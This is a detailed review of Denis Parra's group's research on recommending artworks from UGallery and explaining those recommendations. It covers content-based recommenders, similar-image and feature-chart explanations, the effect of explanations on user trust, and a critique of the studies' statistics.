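# Denis Parra's research on explaining art recommendations and user trust

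## Why explain an art recommendation, and what was known before

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large catalogue that a particular person will probably like. Shops and streaming services use these systems for films, music and books, and researchers have studied those uses at length. Art has received far less attention. It is also difficult to recommend, because people often choose a picture for emotional or aesthetic reasons, while software relies on properties that an expert has labelled or a program can measure. An explanation, such as a line of text or a display showing why the software chose a painting, might reduce this mismatch. Only experiments with users can show whether it does, and whether people then trust the recommendation more.

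Denis Parra, an associate professor of computer science at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, leads the university's research group on human-centered AI and visualization. Between 2017 and 2020, he and Vicente Dominguez, Pablo Messina, Ivania Donoso-Guzmán, Christoph Trattner and others published a series of papers on recommending art. They first worked out which data best predict what people buy, then added explanations to the recommendations and asked users what they thought of them.

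### Paintings that sell only once

The data came from UGallery, an online shop where emerging artists sell original work. *Content-Based Artwork Recommendation* (Messina, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) lists 1,371 customers, 3,490 works and 2,846 purchases. Most customers (871) had bought a single work, and only 53 had bought seven or more. Visitors could filter the catalogue by size, medium or style but got no personal recommendations.

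The standard way to produce such recommendations is collaborative filtering, which finds people whose purchases overlap with yours and suggests what else they bought. It needs no information about the items themselves, but the same items must appear in many people's histories. Customers' purchases at UGallery never overlap, because each painting is one of a kind and goes out of stock with its first sale. Sellers of digital art don't have this problem because they can sell any number of copies. Museums don't have it either, because thousands of visitors can rate the same Rembrandt.

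The group therefore built content-based recommenders, which suggest items with properties similar to those of items a person already liked. Some of these properties are metadata, which are labels such as an artwork's artist, style or subject, and others come from the image itself.

This choice affects what an explanation can contain. A bookshop can tell a customer that other buyers of this novel also bought that one. A content-based recommender has to cite a property of the pictures, which is easy when the property is "seascape" and hard when it is one of several thousand numbers from an image-recognition network. Those unreadable numbers predicted purchases best in the group's first tests, but Messina, Dominguez and colleagues (2017) wrote "we are not too happy about it" in *Exploring Content-based Artwork Recommendation with Metadata and Visual Features*, since nobody could use such features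 to explain a recommendation. Later that year, Dominguez, Messina and colleagues (2017) announced a user study on ways to explain recommendations with these features in *Comparing Neural and Attractiveness-based Visual Features for Artwork Recommendation*.

The group also had a commercial reason. In a gallery, a buyer can meet the artist, who can argue for the work. Dominguez, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues write in *Algorithmic and HCI aspects for explaining recommendations of artistic images* (2020) that nobody plays this persuading role when the buyer scrolls through an online catalogue. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because an artist or gallerist can talk about what a painting means or how it came about, whereas a content-based recommender can only report a resemblance. A sales pitch is also judged by whether the customer buys, which is a poor test of whether they understood anything.

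### What an explanation is for

Recommender-systems researchers Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff identified seven aims for explanations, and Dominguez and colleagues use their list in the 2020 article. Transparency means revealing the properties the recommender used. Scrutability means letting users tell the system when it is wrong about them. The other five aims are trustworthiness, persuasiveness (getting people to take the item), effectiveness (helping them judge it well), efficiency (helping them judge it quickly) and satisfaction with the system.

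These aims can conflict. If a recommender picked a painting for a silly reason, a transparent explanation will reveal it, and trust ought to fall. A persuasive explanation might do better by hiding it. Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based...*, review research from the early 2000s that had already found cases of both kinds. Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation and found that some hard-to-follow ones made people less willing to see the film. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who learned why an automated aid might make errors trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Bilgic and Mooney concluded that an explanation should help users assess a recommendation accurately, not just persuade them to accept it.

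Perceived understanding is whether people say they understood why they got a recommendation, while actual understanding is whether they can correctly explain how the system works. One survey question can measure perceived understanding. Measuring actual understanding is slower because researchers have to ask people how they think the system works and then grade the answers, so most studies skip it. Cramer and colleagues measured actual understanding in their study of an art recommender, and Parra's group later set out to extend that study.

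### The Rijksmuseum experiment

Cramer and colleagues worked with CHIP, a content-based recommender for the Rijksmuseum's collection in Amsterdam. The museum's experts had annotated the works with metadata on artist, place, period, materials, technique, and themes such as animals or musical instruments. A user rated works with one to three stars, and CHIP searched for other works that shared properties with those the user had rated highly.

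The researchers made three versions that differed only in what appeared beneath each recommended work. The plain version showed only the rating stars. The second had a link marked "why?" that opened a window listing the properties the work shared with works the user had liked. This type of explanation, called explanation by metadata, lists the actual criteria behind the choice. The third version instead showed a percentage estimating how likely the work was to interest the user, without giving reasons.

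Each person used one version. They picked six artworks for a short presentation about their taste in art, thinking aloud as they chose. A questionnaire and an interview followed, and the whole session took between 45 minutes and three hours. The participants were volunteers from the researchers' networks and acquaintances of those volunteers. Most were well educated, and their mean age was 34.

The statistical analysis covers 60 of the 82 participants: 22 with the plain version and 19 with each of the others. The researchers excluded people who got no recommendations, overlooked them, or had technical trouble. They also excluded anyone in the "why" group who never used the link. People who open an explanation may already be more interested in the recommendations, so excluding those who didn't, in that group only, could account for some of the difference between the groups.

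Cramer and colleagues defined trust as the willingness to depend on someone or something, with a feeling of relative security, even though things might go wrong. They split it into trust in the system's goals and trust in its competence. Their questionnaire had twelve statements on trust, six of them adapted from an existing scale for automated systems, and they kept ten for the analysis. People rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "I am confident in the system", "I can depend on the system" and, scored in reverse, "The system is deceptive". Answers to the ten statements were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this and has a maximum of 1, was .90). Parra's group later used a single statement, "I trusted the recommendations made". It measures something slightly different, since it is about the recommendations and most of the ten statements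 are about the system as a whole.

The researchers also measured acceptance in two ways. For acceptance of the recommendations, they counted how many of a person's final six works had been recommended. For acceptance of the system, they asked people to imagine they could have a free print of a work from a part of the collection they had not seen. People then said whether they would leaf through a catalogue for two minutes or choose among three works the system picked for them.

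### What explanation changed

The table gives the median for each version, except in the scenario row, which gives counts. Each p-value is the probability of a difference from the plain version at least as large as the one observed, if the two versions did not really differ.

| Measure | Plain (22 people) | "Why" link (19) | p | Confidence percentage (19) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.0 | .025 | 4.0 | .720 |
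| Recommended works among the final six | 1.0 | 2.0 | .013 | 2.0 | .271 |
| Perceived competence (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.5 | .310 | 3.9 | .307 |
| Intent to use again (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.0 | .352 | 4.0 | .247 |
| Chose the system over the catalogue | 11 of 22 | 10 of 19 | not significant | 11 of 19 | not significant |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.7 | .224 | 3.8 | .573 |

With the "why" link, people took more of the recommended works and felt they understood the system better, although only the mean ratings for understanding differed (4.9 and 4.4), not the medians. Their trust in the system, their view of its competence and their willingness to let it choose for them were not significantly higher. The confidence percentage had no significant effect on any measure.

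The p-values for the "why" link are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the direction the researchers had predicted. Doubling them gives the stricter two-sided figure. Acceptance of the recommendations is still significant, at about .026, while perceived understanding is right at the conventional limit of .05. The median acceptance score was also 2 with the confidence percentage, and Cramer and colleagues report no direct test of the "why" link against the percentage on this measure. The evidence that explanations are better than nothing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better than a percentage.

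Median trust was half a point higher with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small and scores that varied by about a point from person to person, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. The study therefore makes a large effect of explanation on trust unlikely, but it cannot rule out a modest one.

### Feeling that one understands, and understanding

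In the interviews, the researchers asked people how they thought the system worked and what criteria it used to choose. Scoring the answers took so long that they did it for only 21 people, all from the plain and "why" groups. They broke each person's answer into single claims, three coders judged each claim right or wrong, and the score was the share of claims that were right. People with the "why" link had a median score of 9.50, against 7.14 for those with the plain version, apparently on a scale of ten (p = .0065, again one-tailed). One person with the plain version wrongly thought the system drew on the tastes of other visitors.

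So explanations improved both how well people thought they understood and how well they actually understood. Among the 21 participants, though, the correlation between the two was only .005. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation, so the result doesn't prove that self-reports are worthless, but it is a good reason not to treat them as a measure of knowledge. The studies by Parra's group rely on self-reports alone.

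### Why trust did not move

Across all 60 participants, people who felt they understood the system tended to trust it more, but giving people explanations did not detectably raise trust. The correlation could exist without understanding causing trust, because someone who enjoys the system may rate every positive statement about it a little higher.

Cramer and colleagues suggest that explanations may have exposed the system's limits. CHIP could cite only the categories its experts had defined. When the researchers asked people why they liked their six works, many talked about colors, a sense of movement or a family memory, but the "why" window wasn't designed to capture such reasons. Some of the labels were also a poor fit for the people reading them. Several people had no idea what a "militia painting" was or why it should interest them, while one art expert found the same label simplistic.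 An explanation that cites a reason you don't share may make you think less of the system, even when you like the painting. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this account is thin, because the people who saw explanations did not rate the system as less competent.

They also suggest that trust matters little here. People have to trust a film recommendation enough to spend two hours watching, but they can see at once whether they like a painting on the screen. They also lose nothing if a museum website makes a bad suggestion. The result may differ where money is at stake. Wang and Benbasat had earlier studied a system that advised people on which digital camera to buy, and found that explaining its reasoning increased belief in its competence and good intentions. UGallery falls between these cases, since its customers can judge a picture at a glance but have to pay for it.

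### Two gaps

Parra's group first discussed the experiment on trust in the 2020 article, where Dominguez and colleagues call it influential and name two limitations. Two earlier papers by Dominguez, Messina and colleagues, *Towards Explanations for Visual Recommender Systems of Artistic Images* (2018) and *The Effect of Explanations and Algorithmic Accuracy on Visual Recommender Systems* (2019), cite the CHIP project but not the experiment.

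One limitation of the study by Cramer and colleagues is that it tested a single recommendation algorithm, so nobody can tell how far the results depended on the quality of the recommendations. That quality may have mattered, because participants rated CHIP's competence at 4.07 out of 7, barely above neutral. Explaining a mediocre recommender's choices might well do less for trust than giving the same explanation for a better one's. The Chilean experiment first reported in 2018 used two algorithms of different accuracy, partly for this reason.

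The other limitation is that users had to click to see the explanation. Excluding those who never clicked only partly fixes this, because users who remained in the "why" group may have clicked only once, for one painting out of many. The published results do not give the number of clicks. In the first Chilean experiment, the explanations were always on screen, and for the 2020 article the group ran a second study that compared optional explanations with ones that users could not avoid.

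## How the system chooses paintings and explains its choices

To find out whether the quality of recommendations affects trust, Parra's group needed two recommenders that worked alike but differed in accuracy. Both turn each painting into a list of numbers, compare that list with the lists for paintings the user has liked, and recommend the closest matches. The only difference is that one recommender gets its numbers from an image-recognition network and the other from seven simple measurements of the picture.

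### From a painting to a list of numbers

The network is AlexNet, which dates from 2012 and learned to classify objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It processes an image in a series of layers, the last of which gives the classification. Dominguez and colleagues resized each painting to 227 by 227 pixels, ran it through the network and used the 4,096 numbers from a late layer, rather than the classification, as the painting's neural features. Similar pictures tend to get similar numbers, even though nobody trained the network on paintings people had liked. But the numbers aren't labelled, so a person can't learn anything about the picture by reading them.

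The attractiveness features come from earlier work by San Pedro and Siersdorfer on what makes photos on Flickr attractive. Parra's group added entropy as a measure of texture. Messina and colleagues give formulas for all seven:

| Feature | What the program calculates |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Average luminance of the pixels |
| Saturation | Average vividness of the colors |
| Sharpness | How abruptly luminance changes between neighboring pixels, relative to the luminance around them |
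| Colorfulness | How far the colors are from gray, and how much they vary |
| Naturalness | How close skin-, grass- and sky-colored pixels come to a typical saturation for skin, grass and sky |
| Contrast | How much luminance varies across the picture |
| Entropy | How evenly the pixels spread over 256 shades of gray |

Some of these features are easier to understand than others, since most people know what a bright picture is but few could say what high entropy looks like. Naturalness can also mislead. The program drops very dark, very light and grayish pixels, then sorts the rest by hue alone, so it can count a lemon as skin.

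### From numbers to a recommendation

Both recommenders compare two paintings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their lists of numbers point in the same direction. The program multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

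A candidate painting gets one similarity for every painting the user liked. The program keeps the K highest and averages them:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Here s₁ is the highest similarity, s₂ the second highest, and so on. If the user has liked fewer than K paintings, the program averages over all of them.

Suppose K is 3. Painting A has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to its three closest matches, so its average score is 0.70. Painting B has similarities of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.70, so it scores 0.72 and the program ranks it first. If K were 1, A would rank first because it has the closest single match. Dominguez and colleagues chose the average because buyers often want a painting that resembles a set of works they liked rather than a near-copy of one. They do not give the value of K they used.

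Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the attractiveness values. A painting that scores 0.2 on all seven features is therefore a perfect match for one that scores 0.8 on all seven, even though the two would look very different on a chart.

### Which data predict purchases

Messina and colleagues compared the two kinds of visual features, along with metadata, on UGallery's purchase records. For each customer who bought again, they gave the recommender only the earlier purchases and had it pick ten works. Recall at 10 is the share of the customer's next purchases that were among those ten. Only about 26% of customers bought again, so the personalized results are based on roughly 360 people.

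| Basis for the recommendation | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|
| Artist, curated labels and all visual features combined | .2414 |
| Favorite artist | .2067 |
| AlexNet | .1571 |
| All curated labels, personalized | .0785 |
| Seven attractiveness features together | .0637 |
| Contrast alone (the best single feature) | .0230 |
| Random choice | .0214 |
| Colorfulness alone (the worst single feature) | .0132 |

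The favorite-artist method recommends more work by artists the customer has bought from. It found about a fifth of the next purchases, more than any other single source of data, though its lead over AlexNet was not statistically significant. Its lists of ten works included only 1.5 artists on average, compared with four or five for the visual methods. That is a drawback for a gallery that wants to promote new artists. The method did worse for customers who had already bought nine or more works, perhaps because they had exhausted what their favorite artists had for sale.

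Messina and colleagues conclude that visual features work better than curated labels such as color, subject and style, but only the neural features did; the seven attractiveness features scored slightly below the labels. The labels were also at a disadvantage because UGallery had only recently begun to fill them in systematically. Only 17% of works had a subject and 19% a style, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well complete labels would do.

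AlexNet found about two and a half times as many purchases as the attractiveness features, and the later user experiment depended on this gap in accuracy. The attractiveness features found three times as many as random choice, but the difference was not significant on this measure after a strict correction for 91 comparisons. When Messina and colleagues tuned the combined recommender for the best results, the attractiveness features got the smallest of its six weights.

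None of the seven features did significantly better than chance on its own. In their 2017 comparison, Dominguez and colleagues had singled out entropy and contrast as more useful than colorfulness, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. For single features, Messina and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the distance between the two values, but the printed formula gives the highest score to the paintings that differ most. This may just be a missing minus sign in the article. If the program had the same error, we can't use the single-feature results to judge these features.

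### What the curators preferred

Purchase records are biased because customers can only buy what they come across, and they may well look first at artists they know. So Messina and colleagues also asked eight UGallery curators to name ten favorite paintings each. They gave every curator five lists of ten recommendations, one list per method, and the curators rated each painting from one to five stars.

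The artist method lost its lead in this test. Curators gave four or five stars to 30% of its top five recommendations, compared with 50% for the neural features and 35% for a set that combined the attractiveness features with an older texture measure. Across all ten recommendations, the artist and neural methods tied at 40%. A combination of all three did best, at 75% of the top five. Messina and colleagues think the artist method suffered because it ignores what a picture looks like, so the works it picks by an artist may not suit the person. They had too few raters, eight, to run significance tests, and gallery curators may not judge paintings as customers do. Still, the neural features did well in both tests, so they are a reasonable choice for the more accurate recommender.

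### Accuracy against explainability

The system can easily cite a favorite artist as a reason for a recommendation. Visual features are harder to use as explanations because people can't interpret the accurate ones, and those they can interpret produce weak recommendations. Messina and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of visual features so that people can inspect the recommendations and have some control over them. They also suggest an interactive map that places similar paintings near each other and marks the user's purchases and the recommended works. The map would not explain why two paintings are close.

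Another approach is to look for numbers inside the network that match properties people can recognize. Dominguez and colleagues checked each of AlexNet's 4,096 numbers against the attractiveness features and found one that rose with brightness. The correlation was .58, which means that brightness accounts for only about a third of the variation in that number. None of the numbers had a correlation above .09 with naturalness. Translating a few of them roughly into words would still leave most of the similarity score unexplained.

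### The two explanations

The group built two explanations, which Dominguez and colleagues first described in their 2018 workshop paper. The similar-image explanation shows each recommended painting next to the three paintings most similar to it among those the user liked. A line of text gives the similarity as a percentage. The feature-chart explanation shows a bar chart of the seven attractiveness features and only the most similar liked painting.

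Similar images can explain either recommender's choices, since both recommenders calculate similarity to paintings the user liked. The chart works only with the attractiveness features, because a chart of the neural features would need 4,096 bars that no one could label. Dominguez and colleagues call the chart a white-box explanation because it shows the properties behind a choice. The similar images show only which liked paintings led to the choice, so the researchers call them a black-box explanation.

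By this standard the chart is more transparent, but that doesn't make it more informative about the user. Although the chart reports the inputs correctly, someone who sees a tall bar for brightness will naturally conclude that the system recommended the painting because they like bright pictures. The system did not determine whether they do. It compared all seven measurements at once, and brightness alone predicted purchases no better than chance.

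The three similar images on screen are the paintings that produced the score if K was 3, but if K was larger, the score also depended on liked paintings that the user never sees. The chart covers only one painting, so it leaves out more of the calculation unless K was 1. With the similar images, users can judge the resemblance for themselves and may notice a shared subject or mood that a chart of brightness and contrast would not show. They may also notice something that played no part in the calculation.

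Both explanations also change the layout. The version without explanations shows five paintings per row, while the other two show one recommended painting per row with its explanation beside it. Users who get explanations therefore see fewer recommendations at a time and may look at each for longer.

Parra's group didn't test metadata as an explanation in these experiments. They compared it with visual features only for predictive accuracy, and the recommenders in the user studies didn't use it. Telling users that a painting was by a favorite artist would have given them a reason that played no part in the choice. It is therefore unclear from these experiments whether the shared labels that Cramer and colleagues displayed at the Rijksmuseum work better or worse than similar images.

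### What came after AlexNet

In *CuratorNet* (Messina, Cartagena and colleagues, 2020), Parra's group replaced AlexNet with a newer network, ResNet, which turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. A second network learns from past purchases how to condense a customer's whole history into a single list of 200 numbers. On a larger set of records from an online art store (2,378 customers and 5,336 purchases), CuratorNet ranked a work the customer had bought above one they hadn't 72.0% of the time. Ranking works by their closest single match among the customer's past purchases did so 71.5% of the time, so the gain on this measure was small.

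That gain makes the recommendations harder to explain. The AlexNet recommender averages similarities to particular paintings, so a screen can show which paintings contributed to a recommendation. CuratorNet merges those paintings before it scores anything, so showing similar images would illustrate a recommendation without showing how it was made. Messina and colleagues left explanations to future work and suggested basing them on textures and objects that researchers can identify inside a network.

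Other researchers used text. Yilma, Aghenda and colleagues (2020), in *Personalised Visual Art Recommendation by Learning Latent Semantic Representations*, trained a topic model on descriptions of 2,368 paintings in London's National Gallery. A topic model finds groups of words that often occur together, such as "Christ", "saint" and "altarpiece". The system recommends paintings with a similar mix of topics and explains them with a word cloud of their shared topics. In a test with 15 people, its recommendations tended to do better than those based on ResNet.

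The next step was to combine text and images. In *The Elements of Visual Art Recommendation*, Yilma and Leiva (2023) compared five recommenders with 11 museum visitors and 100 online participants. They found that text and images did about equally well, and concluded that a combination works best. In the online results, the best combination gave significantly more diverse recommendations than its text or image component alone, but people did not rate it significantly closer to their preferences than either component. *MOSAIC* (2024) presents another recommender that uses more than one kind of data.

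Yilma and Leiva also describe a case where ResNet matched Batoni's allegory of Time ordering Old Age to destroy Beauty with a panel of a donor and Mary Magdalene. The two paintings share colors and shapes, but not a subject. With a similar-image explanation, a user who liked the allegory and was shown it as the reason for recommending the panel might well be puzzled.

*ArtEx* (2025) gave people sliders to set how varied and how popular the recommended art should be. In a study with 151 people, the sliders improved engagement and the quality of the recommendations. They let users control what is recommended but don't explain why a work was chosen.

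Language models can now write explanations for recommendations, and the user studies on films are the most informative so far. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) ran an experiment with 759 people and found that explanations tailored to the viewer made people more willing to watch the film than generic ones did. In 30 follow-up interviews, people linked tailored explanations to greater trust, as long as the explanations fitted their taste in genres and stories, but too much detail felt redundant.

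Recent work on art with language models has concentrated on describing pictures. In *ExpArt-KG*, Kato, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) have a model look up facts in a database of linked information while it writes about an artwork, to make the text more accurate. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) examines which parts of a painting a model draws on for each part of its description. The old difficulty with AlexNet persists in newer networks. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (2026) points out that art platforms now routinely use CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared numerical space, often without a clear idea of which visual concepts that space captures.

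A good description of a painting does not necessarily explain why a recommender chose it. A language model could write that a seascape suits you because of its stormy light, when the recommender actually chose it using 4,096 numbers that nobody can interpret. *From latent factors to language* (2025) avoids this by starting from a recommender whose internal quantities have a meaning, such as how closely a person fits a certain type of user, so the language model can put the actual reasons into words. In the study, 326 people judged the explanations, including how much they trusted them, but it did not involve art.

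## The 2019 experiment on explanations and accuracy

Parra's group had two recommenders of different accuracy and two ways of explaining them. They tested these on people recruited online to learn which presentation participants found most useful and whether that depended on the recommender. Dominguez and colleagues reported the first results at a workshop in October 2018, then published the same experiment at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference in March 2019, adding a statistical model of how participants' answers relate to one another. The 2020 article covers the experiment again as the first of two studies.

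### What the participants did

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and earned $0.40 for about ten minutes' work. They answered questions about themselves and their knowledge of art, then picked at least ten UGallery paintings they liked. The recommenders worked from these likes, not from purchases. The software then assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

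- The **no-explanation group** saw only the recommended paintings.
- The **similar-image group** got the similar-image explanation with both recommenders.
- The **chart group** got the feature chart with the attractiveness features and the similar-image explanation with the neural features, which nobody can put on a readable chart.

Every participant tried both recommenders, in random order. For each one, they rated ten recommended paintings from 1 to 5 and their agreement with six statements from 0 to 100. Two of the statements measured trust and perceived understanding. The others covered relevance ("The art images recommended matched my interests"), diversity, satisfaction with the interface, and willingness to use the system again.

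In this design, each person compares the two recommenders, but different people judge the different explanations. This makes the comparison of recommenders more precise, since someone who gives high scores to everything will give them to both. Dominguez and colleagues explain in the 2020 article that they chose this design to be sure of detecting a difference in accuracy, which had been unclear on some measures in their small test with curators. The design also made the test of explanations weaker, although explanations were the main subject of the study.

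Most of the participants were between 25 and 40, and 57% had a university degree. They weren't shopping for art, so a bad recommendation had no consequences for them. Cramer and colleagues had suspected that trust matters little in such a situation, and this experiment has the same weakness.

### The people left out

Two hundred people finished the study, but the researchers kept only the 121 who passed two attention checks: 41 in the no-explanation group, 41 in the similar-image group and 39 in the chart group. Before seeing the recommendations, participants had to say whether the North Pole is warmer than the Sahara. In the questionnaire afterward, they rated their agreement that an elephant is heavier than a mouse, and had to answer 95 or more to pass.

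In the 2020 article, Dominguez and colleagues write that a valid participant answered "Yes" to the North Pole statement, presumably a slip for "No". If the program applied the rule as printed, it excluded the participants who were paying attention.

The elephant check is a problem for a different reason. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but dropping people for something that happens after the groups have been treated differently can undo this. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found that 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals either dropped people for such reasons or adjusted for something measured after treatment. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that dropping people can cause bias even when failure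 rates are equal, because different kinds of people may fail in each group. They also show that the risk of bias grows as fewer people pass.

Almost 40% of participants in this experiment failed the checks. If the chart bored some people into skipping the questions, dropping them would leave the more patient users and make the chart look better than it was. A bias in the other direction is just as possible. Dominguez and colleagues don't report how many people failed each check or how many each group lost, so readers can't estimate the effect. A check placed entirely before the recommendations would have avoided the problem.

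### What people reported

The table gives the mean scores for the three most relevant statements. A dagger marks a score significantly higher than that of the no-explanation group with the same recommender.

| Group | Recommender | Explanation | Understanding | Relevance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Neural | None | 66.2 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| No explanation | Attractiveness | None | 51.4 | 53.6 | 63.7 |
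| Similar image | Neural | Similar images | 83.5† | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| Similar image | Attractiveness | Similar images | 74.0† | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Chart | Neural | Similar images | 84.2† | 82.3† | 77.7 |
| Chart | Attractiveness | Feature chart | 70.4† | 56.2 | 55.4 |

Explanations raised perceived understanding by 17 to 23 points, whichever recommender people were using. This is the experiment's clearest result about explanations.

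The difference in accuracy was just as clear. In all three groups, people found the neural recommendations significantly more relevant and gave the paintings higher ratings. Dominguez and colleagues compared the two recommenders on seven measures in each group and found significant differences in 17 of the 21 comparisons. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about one significant difference. So neural features did better with people looking at the pictures, as they had in the purchase records.

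The attractiveness features scored higher than the neural features only on diversity. Without explanations, people gave the attractiveness features 69.4 for diversity and the neural features 46.1. The neural score rose significantly in the chart group, to 65.3, even though the recommender chose paintings the same way for everyone. The layout may be responsible, since people notice more easily that paintings look alike when five share a row.

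Even people who saw only the pictures, with no explanation, said they understood the neural recommendations better than the others (66.2 against 51.4, a significant difference). Perhaps a painting close to their taste seemed to need no explanation, while a poor match left them wondering why it was recommended. If so, the understanding scores partly measure how good the recommendations are, and people can give a high score without knowing how the system works.

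### The argument that accuracy comes first

Dominguez and colleagues had expected the most transparent explanation to be the most useful. Instead, people who saw the chart said they understood the recommendations (70.4) but found them less relevant (56.2) and trusted them little (55.4). The researchers conclude that trust was low because the recommendations weren't relevant enough.

The strongest form of the argument is that an explanation earns trust only if the recommendations are good. An explanation lets people check the basis for a recommendation. When the recommendations suit them, the similar images confirm that the system has identified their taste. But a clear explanation of poor recommendations shows people what the choices were based on, and they have no reason to trust the next one. Dominguez and colleagues wrote in 2018 that explanations had a stronger positive effect with the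 more accurate recommender, and that with neural features they "improved both dimensions", understanding and trust. By 2020, Dominguez and colleagues had turned this into advice for developers, writing that people must see the algorithm as competent before they will trust it, and that designing an interface around an inaccurate one "will most likely fail".

The best evidence for this is the difference in trust between the two recommenders, which was 5.6 points without explanations, 13.2 in the similar-image group and 22.3 in the chart group. Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Each person judged both recommenders, so a group's preference for one over the other can't be explained by its members being more trusting in general.

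The picture ratings follow a similar pattern. The average for neural recommendations was 3.55 without explanations, 3.67 in the similar-image group and 3.90 in the chart group. For recommendations based on attractiveness features, the averages were 3.23, 3.00 and 2.99 in the same order. None of the differences between groups was significant, but they are what you would expect if explanations make a good recommender look better and a bad one look worse. This would also fit the Rijksmuseum result, since CHIP's rating for competence was middling.

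### Did explanations change trust?

With neural features, trust was 6.6 points higher in the similar-image group and 8.4 points higher in the chart group than among people who got no explanation. With attractiveness features, it was 1.0 point lower with similar images and 8.3 points lower with the chart. None of these four differences was significant, so the 2018 statement that explanations improved trust in the neural recommendations is stronger than the table published with it supports.

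This doesn't show that explanations had no effect on trust. The papers don't give standard deviations, but the significance marks give a rough idea of what the experiment could detect. Across all comparisons with the no-explanation group on the 100-point scales, the smallest significant difference is 13.3 points and the largest non-significant one is 12.7. If trust scores varied about as much as the others, a difference in trust would have needed to reach about 13 points to be significant. The experiment would probably have missed an increase of seven or eight points, which would still be worth having.

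With neural features, the similar-image and chart groups saw the same kind of explanation. The researchers could therefore have run a more sensitive test by combining the two groups (80 people) and comparing them with the 41 people who got no explanation. The combined group's mean trust was about 7.5 points higher, but none of the papers reports this comparison.

The widening difference between recommenders also needs its own test. A difference that is significant with explanations but not without them doesn't show that explanations increased it, because two groups can have almost the same effect and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Researchers have to compare the effects directly. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) include this mistaken inference in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*.

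Here that means testing whether 13.2 is significantly larger than 5.6, and whether 22.3 is. Such a test looks for an interaction, which means that the effect of the explanation depends on the recommender. The group had predicted an interaction, but Dominguez and colleagues report in the 2020 article that they found no significant one between the two factors in their statistical model. They don't give a separate test for trust. Interactions are hard to detect with 121 people, and the 16.7-point increase in the chart group is large enough that a direct test might confirm it. Until someone runs one, the claim that explanations help accurate recommenders more is a reasonable hypothesis that fits the averages.

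There are also errors in the reporting:

- **Wrong scores.** In the text of the 2019 paper, Dominguez and colleagues give the trust scores as 65.8 and 59.7 without explanations, 76.1 and 65.9 with similar images, and 78.2 and 58.7 in the chart group. These are the scores for willingness to use the system again. The correct trust scores happen to have the same pattern of significance, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.
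- **Wrong threshold.** To allow for three comparisons between groups, the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three. The result is 0.017, but both early papers print 0.0017. If this is only a misprint, nothing changes. If the researchers really used 0.0017, their test was ten times too strict and they may have missed some real differences. Correcting it would lower the bar from about 13 points to about 10, which is still more than any of the differences in trust.
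- **Missing marks.** The 2020 article repeats the averages without marking which differences between groups were significant. Someone who reads only that version can't tell from the table that the differences in trust were not.

The 2020 article is also inconsistent about transparency. In discussing this experiment, Dominguez and colleagues say their first hypothesis was right, including its prediction that the most transparent explanation would be the most useful. They later conclude that more transparent interfaces are not always the best option. The later conclusion fits the data better, because the chart did no better than similar images on understanding, relevance or trust.

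### Why the chart scored low

The lowest trust score in the experiment, 55.4, was for the chart with the weaker recommender. In the chart group, the explanation changed along with the recommender, so the 22.3-point difference can't be attributed to accuracy alone. The similar-image group saw the same kind of explanation both times, so its 13.2-point difference is a fairer measure of the effect of accuracy.

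To judge the chart itself, we have to compare it with similar images as an explanation for the same recommender. For the recommender based on attractiveness features, trust was 7.3 points lower with the chart, relevance 5.5 points lower and understanding 3.6 points lower, but none of these differences was significant. The ratings of the paintings were practically identical, at 2.99 and 3.00, so if the chart did reduce trust, it didn't do so by making people like the paintings less.

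That allows for an explanation that has little to do with accuracy. People may find a bar showing entropy or contrast an unconvincing reason to recommend a painting, as some visitors to the Rijksmuseum site did with "militia painting". The chart also came with one similar painting, while the other explanation had three. Dominguez and colleagues acknowledge this difference in the 2020 article and say it could have affected people's experience. Someone who sees three familiar paintings has more chances to spot a convincing resemblance.

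Chance differences between the groups could also account for part of the result. The neural scores of the similar-image and chart groups give a rough idea of how large chance differences can be, because both groups saw the same interface. Their trust scores differed by only 1.8 points, but diversity differed by 6.5 and satisfaction by 6.7. The 7.3-point drop in trust with the chart is not much larger than the diversity and satisfaction differences.

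The chart group's satisfaction score for the neural recommendations may be a copying error. It is 69.9, the same as the no-explanation group's, although the chart group was 12.4 points more willing to use the system again. The match could also be a coincidence.

The researchers found one significant difference between the chart and similar images. They asked people how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt. For recommendations based on attractiveness features, the group that saw the chart averaged 16.4 and the group that saw similar images averaged 6.6. But the chart group also scored higher (13.3 against 7.6) for the neural recommendations, when both groups saw similar images. So the chart group may have contained more irritable people, or irritation may have carried over from one half of the session to the other.

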